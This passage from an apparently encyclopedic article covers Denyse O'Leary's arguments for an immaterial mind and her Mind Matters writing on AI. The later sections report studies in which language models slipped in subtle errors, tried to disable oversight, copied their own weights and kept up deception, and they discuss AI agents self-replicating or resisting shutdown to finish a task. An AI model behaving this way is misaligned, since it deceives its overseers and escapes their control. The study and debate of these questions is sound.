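Gefter's article also started a quarrel between O'Leary and Novella. In NeuroLogica Blog's *Reports of the Demise of Materialism Are Premature* (2008), Novella argued that the ID movement had failed against evolution, at Dover and elsewhere, and was now looking for an easier target in neuroscience. Five days later, in NeuroLogica Blog's *More on Methodological Naturalism* (2008), he explained that under methodological naturalism, whatever scientists can investigate counts as natural. He wrote that even a hypothesis that the universe is intelligent would qualify if it made testable predictions.

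O'Leary replied at Uncommon Descent in *Methodological naturalism* (2008) that limiting science to natural causes means little when nobody knows everything that is in nature. If animals have telepathy, as the biologist Rupert Sheldrake thinks, telepathy is natural. Novella answered that her conclusion was very close to his starting premise.

She also complained that scientists use the rule to protect bad ideas, such as the idea that people are never really unselfish. Her example was Marilyn Mock, a Texan who, at a foreclosure auction, met a stranger in tears over losing her home. Mock bought the house for about $30,000 and let the woman repay what she could afford. O'Leary predicted that a methodological naturalist would look for a chimpanzee that did something similar or attribute a selfish motive to Mock.

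Novella replied that biologists had moved past this decades ago. Natural selection can favour real concern for others in a social species, so the concern can be unselfish even if the capacity for it spread because it helped its bearers survive. O'Leary then undercut her own example by suggesting that human intelligence lets people imagine how others feel, and that this accounts "scientifically" for Mock's behaviour, which is the kind of natural explanation the rule requires. She also wrote that the rule depends on the belief that humans cannot have motives absent in chimpanzees. Novella asked where she had found this, and her post gives no source.

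### *The Immortal Mind*: split brains

Egnor and O'Leary's book came out 18 years later and has a more definite theory. Following Thomas Aquinas, they divide the mind's powers into two groups. They hold that movement, sensation, memory and emotion are material powers of the brain that animals also have, while abstract thought and moral choice are immaterial and unique to humans. They use medical evidence to argue that brain damage affects the first group but not the second.

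They begin with an operation for severe epilepsy. The surgeon cuts the corpus callosum, a bundle of about 200 million fibres joining the two halves of the brain, so that a seizure cannot spread across it. Roger Sperry won a Nobel Prize for showing what this does to perception. A patient can name an object shown only to the left hemisphere, because that side usually controls speech. If the object is shown only to the right hemisphere, the patient often cannot name it but can pick it out with the left hand.

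Egnor performed the operation early in his career and thought the man was the same person afterwards. He writes that he found no sign that such patients' minds had split, in a passage quoted in The Federalist's *Neuroscience Offers Surprising Evidence for the Existence of the Soul* (2025). O'Leary (2025) explained this in Mind Matters by saying that surgeons can divide perception, which is material, but not intellect or will.

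The neuroscientist Christof Koch thinks that split-brain surgery leaves a patient with two minds, Mind Matters (2025) reported. If so, the patient's statement that he feels like one person comes from the hemisphere that can talk. Ordinary behaviour is also a weak test of whether there are two minds, because the two halves still share a body, a past and the deeper brain structures that the surgeon leaves intact. Each half can also pick up cues from what the other makes the body do.

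Some neuroscientists agree with Egnor that consciousness stays single, but they look for the explanation in the remaining connections. In 2025 Tyler Santander and colleagues reported in *PNAS* that about a centimetre of uncut corpus callosum had kept one patient's hemispheres working together, while a complete cut widely disrupted coordination between hemispheres. Integration therefore seems to depend on how much tissue is left. Egnor and O'Leary could assign that kind of integration to perception, but they would have to say what a divided intellect would look like, if one were possible.

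### Penfield's electrode

Wilder Penfield (1891–1976), a neurosurgeon in Montreal, operated on epilepsy patients while they were awake, touching the exposed brain with an electrode to find tissue he had to spare. According to the book, as quoted in Catholic Insight's *The Immortal Mind*, stimulation and seizures produce movements, sensations, emotions or memories, "but never reasoning or free will", so no seizure makes a person do arithmetic. Egnor and O'Leary infer that reasoning and will lie outside the brain. They returned to Penfield in Mind Matters' *Why Egnor Finds Neuroscientists' Lack of Curiosity "Unbelievable"* (2026), where O'Leary suggested that neuroscientists do not want to know about findings that challenge materialism.

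A materialist can explain the pattern by saying that electrical stimulation is too crude to evoke reasoning. An electrode excites a patch of neurons at once, which may be enough to cause a twitch or a flash of light. A chain of reasoning needs ordered activity across many regions, which a jolt to one of them is unlikely to produce. Stimulation can, however, stop a patient from speaking or calculating, and surgeons use it to find areas they should avoid cutting. Aquinas held that the intellect works on images supplied by the senses, so Egnor and O'Leary can say that the current interrupts this supply. But then their theory is compatible with stimulation either affecting reasoning or not, and Penfield's failure to evoke reasoning is no longer evidence for it.

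The word "never" is also too strong. Penfield himself described "forced thinking", in which a seizure begins with an intrusive thought. In 2009 Michel Desmurget and colleagues stimulated the parietal cortex of awake patients, who reported wanting to move a hand or foot. Such an urge is closer to the will than a twitch is, though it is not a considered decision.

### Near-death experiences and sudden lucidity

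Some people who come close to death later describe leaving their bodies or meeting dead relatives. Egnor and O'Leary give the most weight to "veridical" cases, in which patients whose brains had stopped working report events that others later confirm. O'Leary takes these as proof that the mind can operate for a time apart from the body. Hassert called near-death research a weaker part of *The Spiritual Brain* because the evidence is so contentious, and the Center for Bioethics and Human Dignity's reviewer did not find the evidence in the later book conclusive.

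Such an experience is hard to date, because the patient may form the memory before the brain fails or after it recovers. Sam Parnia and colleagues tried to solve this problem by showing images on a screen near hospital patients during cardiac arrest. They reported in 2023 that none of the 28 survivors they interviewed identified an image. The sample was too small to settle the question, because few of those patients had anything like an out-of-body experience. In 2025 Charlotte Martial and colleagues proposed a physical account in *Nature Reviews Neurology*, in which falling oxygen and rising carbon dioxide set off a surge of chemical signals in the brain. Their model could explain why the experiences are so vivid, but it would not explain accurate reports of things the patient could not have perceived. Materialists doubt that any such report is documented well enough to need explaining.

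Veridical cases also conflict with the book's theory. In Mind Matters' *Surprisingly Polite Response to Non-Materialist Book on the Mind*, O'Leary lists sensation and memory among the material powers of the brain. A patient who watches an operation from the ceiling and remembers it afterwards is using both. If the patient's brain had really stopped, the case would refute the division of powers that she and Egnor base their split-brain argument on.

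The same problem arises with terminal lucidity, in which people with advanced dementia suddenly talk clearly and recognise their families, often shortly before they die. Skeptic's *The Latest Research on Consciousness* calls it a "puzzling phenomenon" when introducing an interview with Koch, and no one has a well-tested explanation. But recognising a daughter takes memory, so on Egnor and O'Leary's own account the brain must be involved. Dementia probably sometimes blocks abilities without destroying them. Most of the evidence comes from the recollections of relatives and carers, and researchers would need to record brain activity during an episode to find out what changes.

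### From immaterial to immortal

O'Leary grants that near-death experiences cannot show that the soul is immortal, because the only witnesses are people who came back. She and Egnor instead make a philosophical argument that living things die by coming apart, which the soul cannot do because it has no parts. In O'Leary (2025), a report on a debate between Egnor and Michael Shermer, the founder of *Skeptic*, she writes that the soul cannot "dis-integrate" because nothing integrated it in the first place. Immanuel Kant answered a version of this argument in 1787, writing that something without parts could still fade away by degrees, as consciousness does when it dims.

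A reviewer for the Center for Bioethics and Human Dignity welcomed the book and said it did not overstate the medical results. However, the reviewer overstates them by reporting that consciousness remains single in every documented case, which Koch disputes. The reviewer also reports that biochemistry has no causal role in decisions, even though some drugs for Parkinson's disease have turned cautious patients into compulsive gamblers.

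O'Leary had expected atheists to attack the book and was surprised by how polite they were. Egnor discussed it with Shermer and Koch in The Michael Shermer Show's *A Debate on the Mind, Soul, and the Afterlife*, released in June 2025, and met Shermer again on Piers Morgan's programme in July. O'Leary contrasted this politeness with the reception of *The Spiritual Brain* and thought that people had begun to sense that materialism was failing to account for the evidence. Politeness is weak evidence of that, and Koch was not a typical opponent, since one of his own books argues that consciousness is widespread and that no computation can produce it, according to his introduction in Skeptic's *A Debate on the Mind, Soul, and the Afterlife*. Mind Matters has since announced another book by Egnor and O'Leary that follows this one.

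## Writing and editing at Mind Matters

O'Leary has made much of her case for an immaterial mind at Mind Matters, which belongs to the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence, a programme of the Discovery Institute. Like her books, the center's work starts from the conviction that people are more than machines, which the center applies to computers.

### The Bradley Center

The institute announced the center in June 2018 in Mind Matters' *The Threat, Promise, and Limits of AI*. It asked whether humans show "evidence of purpose in our making" or are "meat-clad robots" that arose by chance through unguided evolution. It also worried that AI might take jobs, erode privacy or, as Stephen Hawking feared, lead to catastrophe. It did not trust the media or technology companies to deal with these questions, because it thought the media liked to scare people and the companies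 had their own interests to protect.

The Walter Bradley Center launched on July 11, 2018, at the Museum of Flight in Seattle. Its director is Robert Marks, an electrical engineer at Baylor University who has written widely on neural networks. He is also editor-in-chief of *BIO-Complexity*, a journal for ID research, according to AI and Faith's *Talking with Robert Marks, Director of the Walter Bradley Center*. The center is named after Walter Bradley, an engineer who co-wrote *The Mystery of Life's Origin* (1984), which argues that life could not have arisen from random chemistry.

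Marks read out a speech by William Dembski, who could not attend. *How Humans Can Thrive in a World of Increasing Automation* argued that there was "zero evidence" that machines would match human intelligence. Dembski described existing AI as a collection of programs for narrow tasks such as chess and Go. To rival people, he argued, it would need a "master algorithm" that could match the right method to any problem. He thought the "no free lunch" theorems, which he had also used against natural selection, ruled out such an algorithm.

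The speech has aged badly, because a single language model can now write software, translate and work on mathematics, although nobody assembled it from separate programs for each. The theorems do not rule this out, because machines, like living things, do not face every possible problem. Dembski's practical aims for the center have held up better. He wanted it to promote education, healthy habits with technology and businesses in poor countries, and to encourage AI's full development within ethical limits.

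The Bradley Center's *About the Center* says its mission is to study AI "in light of the enduring truth of human exceptionalism". The center wants machines to be servants, and opposes people who expect them to save or replace humanity. Its first research aim is to describe the fundamental differences between natural and artificial intelligence, which assumes that such differences exist.

### O'Leary's role and output

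According to its *About* page, Mind Matters publishes news, analysis and podcasts about human and artificial intelligence. Marks hosts the podcast, and O'Leary edits the written part. The page is undated and does not give her term as editor. Her signed articles from July 2025 describe her as a freelance journalist and author, with no mention of an editorial post.

She was writing for the site within months of its launch. Some of her early articles are unsigned, but her author archive, Mind Matters' *Denyse O'Leary*, lists them. At Uncommon Descent she posted as "News", but the short items in Mind Matters' *Briefs* are listed without bylines, so there is no good reason to credit her with any particular one.

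By May 2026 the archive had at least 43 pages of up to 20 articles each, or roughly 800 articles in total. A page from autumn 2018 lists 19 articles, nearly all about technology, mainly Google, social media, robots and jobs. One of the few exceptions is about whether big brains matter to human intelligence.

By contrast, later pages list few articles on AI. In about September 2024, one article in twenty at Mind Matters was about computers as minds. The others covered subjects such as octopuses that hunt with fish, plants that may see, free will and the arrest of Telegram's chief executive. Late that year, Mind Matters listed 17 of her articles, one of them on AI. It was about the philosopher Jonathan Birch's warning that people will come into conflict over whether AI is conscious. Two Mind Matters pages from about the spring and early summer of 2025 list 33 articles between them, none on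 AI.

O'Leary came to write regularly about panpsychism, the view that everything is conscious to some degree. She does not hold this view, but she treats its popularity as a sign that materialism is failing. In an article listed by Mind Matters, she wrote that if panpsychism gains ground, scientists can at last admit that the human mind exists, "along with the cabbage mind and possibly the electron mind".

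Mind Matters kept covering AI as O'Leary lost interest in it. In mid-2024 its *Artificial Intelligence* listing had about twenty recent items, on deepfakes, chatbot errors and the chance of a stock market bubble. That listing also mostly omits bylines, so her author archive may understate how much she wrote about the subject.

### Google, jobs and writers' pay

Much of O'Leary's 2018 writing on technology does not depend on any theory of the mind. In an article on privacy, she quoted a Dr. Dinerstein on a study of credit card records from 1.1 million people in 10,000 stores. The records had no names, but four pieces of outside information were enough to identify 90 per cent of the shoppers. Citing the engineer Karl Stephan, she also reported that a Chinese company had supplied Zimbabwe with AI in exchange for access to its facial recognition database.

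Her complaint about Google was more political. She wrote that the one-party state was the only model of government the company would be likely to know, and described the "unchallenged manipulation of search engine results during elections" as a new phenomenon. A dominant search engine could influence voters by changing its rankings, but her wording assumes that Google had done so deliberately.

By 2024 she was at least as worried about governments as about companies. She wrote about Brazil's ban on X and warned in a headline that "pre-crime" laws were coming to Canada. She also wrote that large platforms had made censorship easy by complying with it.

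O'Leary was calmer about automation's effect on jobs than many commentators. Following the economist Jay Richards, she expected workers to retool, and she added that this brings "change, work, cost, and risk". She thought robots such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner succeeded partly because they do work people would rather avoid and do not look like people. She also wrote about Karl Marx's prediction that capitalism would fall when machines replaced human labour.

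O'Leary later took up a question closer to her own trade, how writers should be paid when companies train chatbots on their work. She doubted that lawsuits were the best way and suggested bargaining for something like Public Lending Right, under which governments pay authors for library use of their books. For artists, she thought the law could make AI companies record where their images came from and compensate the copyright holders, though she passed on Marks's warning that users might end up paying. These proposals are sensible, but tracing an image's sources is harder than she makes it sound, because a model usually draws on a vast number of images and no single one accounts for the result.

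### What machines can do

In October 2018 O'Leary wrote about Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. Its program AlphaGo had beaten the best human players of the board game Go. Mind Matters' *Deep Learning won't solve AI* (2018) quotes him as saying that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on data, was "definitely not enough to solve AI". He expected to need another six to twelve breakthroughs. He said that AlphaGo did not understand language and that his team wanted to build up to reasoning in "maths, language, and logic".

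O'Leary herself added the difficulty that language is imprecise, that people constantly renegotiate what words mean, and that interpreting language correctly often takes emotional intelligence.

Machines have since made great progress on all three of Hassabis's abilities. His company announced in July 2025 that a version of its Gemini model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians, and earned a gold-medal score. The model took the questions and produced its proofs in ordinary language, within the contestants' time limit, so it had to combine maths, language and logic.

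Hassabis has also shortened his own list, telling CMSWire that general AI may need "one or two more big breakthroughs", perhaps in memory and continual learning. He could still be right that deep learning alone is not enough. O'Leary's doubt about language is harder to defend, because chatbots routinely handle vague requests, jokes and sarcasm. Either machines have acquired some working equivalent of the emotional intelligence she thought this required, or it requires less than that.

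Her view of creativity is harder to test. In another 2018 article she wrote that serious literature will always come from "blood, toil, tears and sweat", because it has to portray the human condition accurately. Readers could judge whether a machine's novel does that. But if a novel counts as serious only when its author has suffered, her claim excludes machines by definition, however good their prose, and doesn't predict what AI will be able to write.

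O'Leary was still sceptical of chatbots in July 2025, when xAI's Grok posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. In a piece listed by Mind Matters, she wrote that boosters portray chatbots as magic although they face what is "probably a hard limit". The incident is weak evidence for a limit on ability, because Grok may have been following its instructions. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reported that xAI had just told the bot not to avoid politically incorrect claims, and that its instructions and source material probably contributed to the posts.

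### Why would a machine want anything?

O'Leary made her longest early argument about dangerous AI in *How AI could run the world* (Mind Matters, 2018). The article concerns a story by the physicist Max Tegmark that opens his book *Life 3.0* and ran in the magazine Nautilus in September 2017. In the story, a company's secret team, the Omegas, builds an AI called Prometheus. Prometheus watches hundreds of films, learns to predict how audiences will react and starts making its own. Films and documentaries about nuclear war then help build public support for disarmament.

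She found it odd that Prometheus could understand life without living it, but her main objection was that Tegmark gives the machine desires and a plan without explaining why it would have either. She argued that great computing power would not be enough to produce them, and that science fiction has to sound like science and can't fill such a gap with magic, as a fairy tale can. She blamed the omission partly on science readers who had let Tegmark claim without evidence that parallel universes exist. That complaint is about his other work and has no bearing on Prometheus.

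The question is easy to answer for this story, because the Omegas are the ones who plan to take over the world. Her objection is stronger against stories in which an AI turns on its makers, but even there the machine need not have desires like a person's. A chess program sacrifices pieces to reach checkmate, although nobody thinks it wants to win. Similarly, an AI agent given a goal by its user could resist being switched off because it can't finish the task once it is off.

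That possibility came up again in two of O'Leary's four AI articles from mid-2025. The other two covered Grok and a review by the technology writer Erik Larson. Mind Matters' *Can Chatbots Really Scheme Against Us?* (2025) quotes *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), in which Alexander Meinke and colleagues reported that five leading models could scheme. In their tests, models slipped subtle mistakes into their answers, tried to disable oversight and tried to copy to another server what appeared to be their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). OpenAI's o1 kept up its deception in answer to more than 85 per cent of follow-up questions.

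O'Leary contrasted this with a conversation between ChatGPT and an unnamed man in the industry, who thought models had picked up scheming from science fiction and human history. ChatGPT responded that it had no goals or desires but could "reproduce scheming behavior if that's what the pattern demands". O'Leary thought the answers sounded well rehearsed. She concluded that chatbots cannot really scheme, because the work of programmers and crowdworkers explains their behavior, and she compared worrying about scheming to believing that space aliens are spying on us.

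A chatbot's account of itself is poor evidence either way, as O'Leary partly recognised when she called the answers polished. Her explanation fits the experiments but doesn't make them less worrying, because a model that disables its monitoring is no longer monitored, even if it learned the pattern from fiction. She addresses inner motives, whereas Meinke and colleagues had mainly described behaviour.

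*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) offered better grounds for doubt. It compares research on AI scheming with earlier attempts to teach apes language, which failed because of researcher bias, loose methods and unclear standards of evidence. It finds many of the scheming studies too weak to support strong claims "either way", which counts against both O'Leary's flat "No" and the alarm about scheming.

The next day she asked whether a chatbot could copy itself to escape a shutdown. Mind Matters' *An Evil Chatbot Clones Itself… Sci-fi or Real Life Threat?* (2025) relies on Eugenio Darbesio, who wrote *Computers and Evolution*. He pointed out that copying software to another server takes login details, permissions and a full installation. System managers do this every day, but he found it absurd that a program might suddenly decide to do it without instructions. He thought that about as likely as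 him connecting to a NASA server and sending a rocket to Mars. O'Leary agreed and joked that film producers must have a dozen such scripts.

Darbesio was describing a chatbot that can only talk. An agent can run commands, and if it already has the passwords and permissions, an installation is a routine task. In December 2024, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University had reported that agents built on two freely available models could copy themselves when told to, succeeding in 50 per cent of trials with one model and 90 per cent with the other. Because those agents were acting on instructions, the result doesn't contradict Darbesio's point about initiative. But in the passage O'Leary had quoted a day earlier, Meinke and colleagues described models trying to copy themselves to pursue some other goal.

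In these articles, O'Leary treats an AI takeover mostly as a story, and spends more time on why people believe it than on how it might happen. She doesn't directly address the argument that AI could cause human extinction.

### Whether there is anyone inside

No list of achievements can refute her separate claim that machines have no minds. Judges who mark an olympiad proof check that each step follows from earlier ones, not whether the author understood the proof or felt anything while writing it. O'Leary could accept that AI will one day do everything people do and still hold that it has no inner life.

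Her reason, she wrote in an article on the philosopher Andy Clark in about September 2024, was that the steps by which a computer works through a problem "involve nothing that would generate mental states". Eric Holloway, a fellow of the center, had argued the point at greater length two months earlier in Mind Matters' *Tech Hype Watch* (2024), using the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment. In it, someone in a room who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook for answering Chinese messages. The replies look fluent, but the person understands none of them, and Searle concluded that a computer following rules does not understand either.

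Holloway was answering the writer Robert Wright, who thinks that modern language models have overcome this objection. The models represent words as lists of numbers, and words with related meanings have similar lists. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a list close to the one for "queen". Holloway replied that this is only a more complicated rulebook, and that a computer can never be anything else.

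The usual answer to Searle is that the person in the room is only part of a larger system, which may understand Chinese even though the person does not. Searle replied that the person could memorise the rulebook and still not understand a word. His critics say that someone running such a vast set of rules might contain an understanding that they could not report.

This answer draws on functionalism, the theory that what makes something a mental state is the job it does. On this view, pain is whatever state injury causes that leads a creature to protect itself and avoid the same harm again. What the creature is made of does not matter. Tegmark takes the same view of intelligence, saying in 80,000 Hours' *Max Tegmark on how a 'put-up-or-shut-up' resolution led him to work* that it makes no difference whether carbon or silicon processes the information. The philosopher David Chalmers considered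 consciousness by imagining surgeons replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same work. The person would still behave normally and insist that nothing had changed. Chalmers thinks their experience would probably survive, because it would be strange for it to fade without their noticing.

Functionalism does not imply that today's chatbots are conscious. They may lack the right organisation, and functionalists disagree about what that is. Many philosophers also doubt that organisation is enough. A perfect simulation of a storm doesn't make anything wet, and consciousness might likewise depend on the biology of living cells. Someone who holds that view can deny that computers have minds without believing in a soul.

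O'Leary and Holloway's argument depends on the soul, or something like it. A single neuron firing looks no more like a thought than a switch closing does, so O'Leary's objection to computers applies equally to the brain, as she would agree. Holloway also states the Church–Turing thesis as the claim that everything physical reduces to computation, though it is normally a narrower claim about which problems a step-by-step procedure can solve. On his version, the brain is a computer too, so if computers cannot understand, people can understand only through something nonphysical. Readers who doubt that such a thing exists could equally conclude that computation can produce understanding.

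Machine-written proofs pose a different problem for O'Leary. She and Egnor hold that abstract thought is immaterial and unique to humans, and few activities are more abstract than mathematics. She can say that these machines get their intelligence from their programmers and from the mathematicians whose work they were trained on, much as she explained the scheming chatbots. But if a physical system can complete a long proof without an immaterial mind, then a person's ability to reason is no longer good evidence that the person has an immaterial mind.
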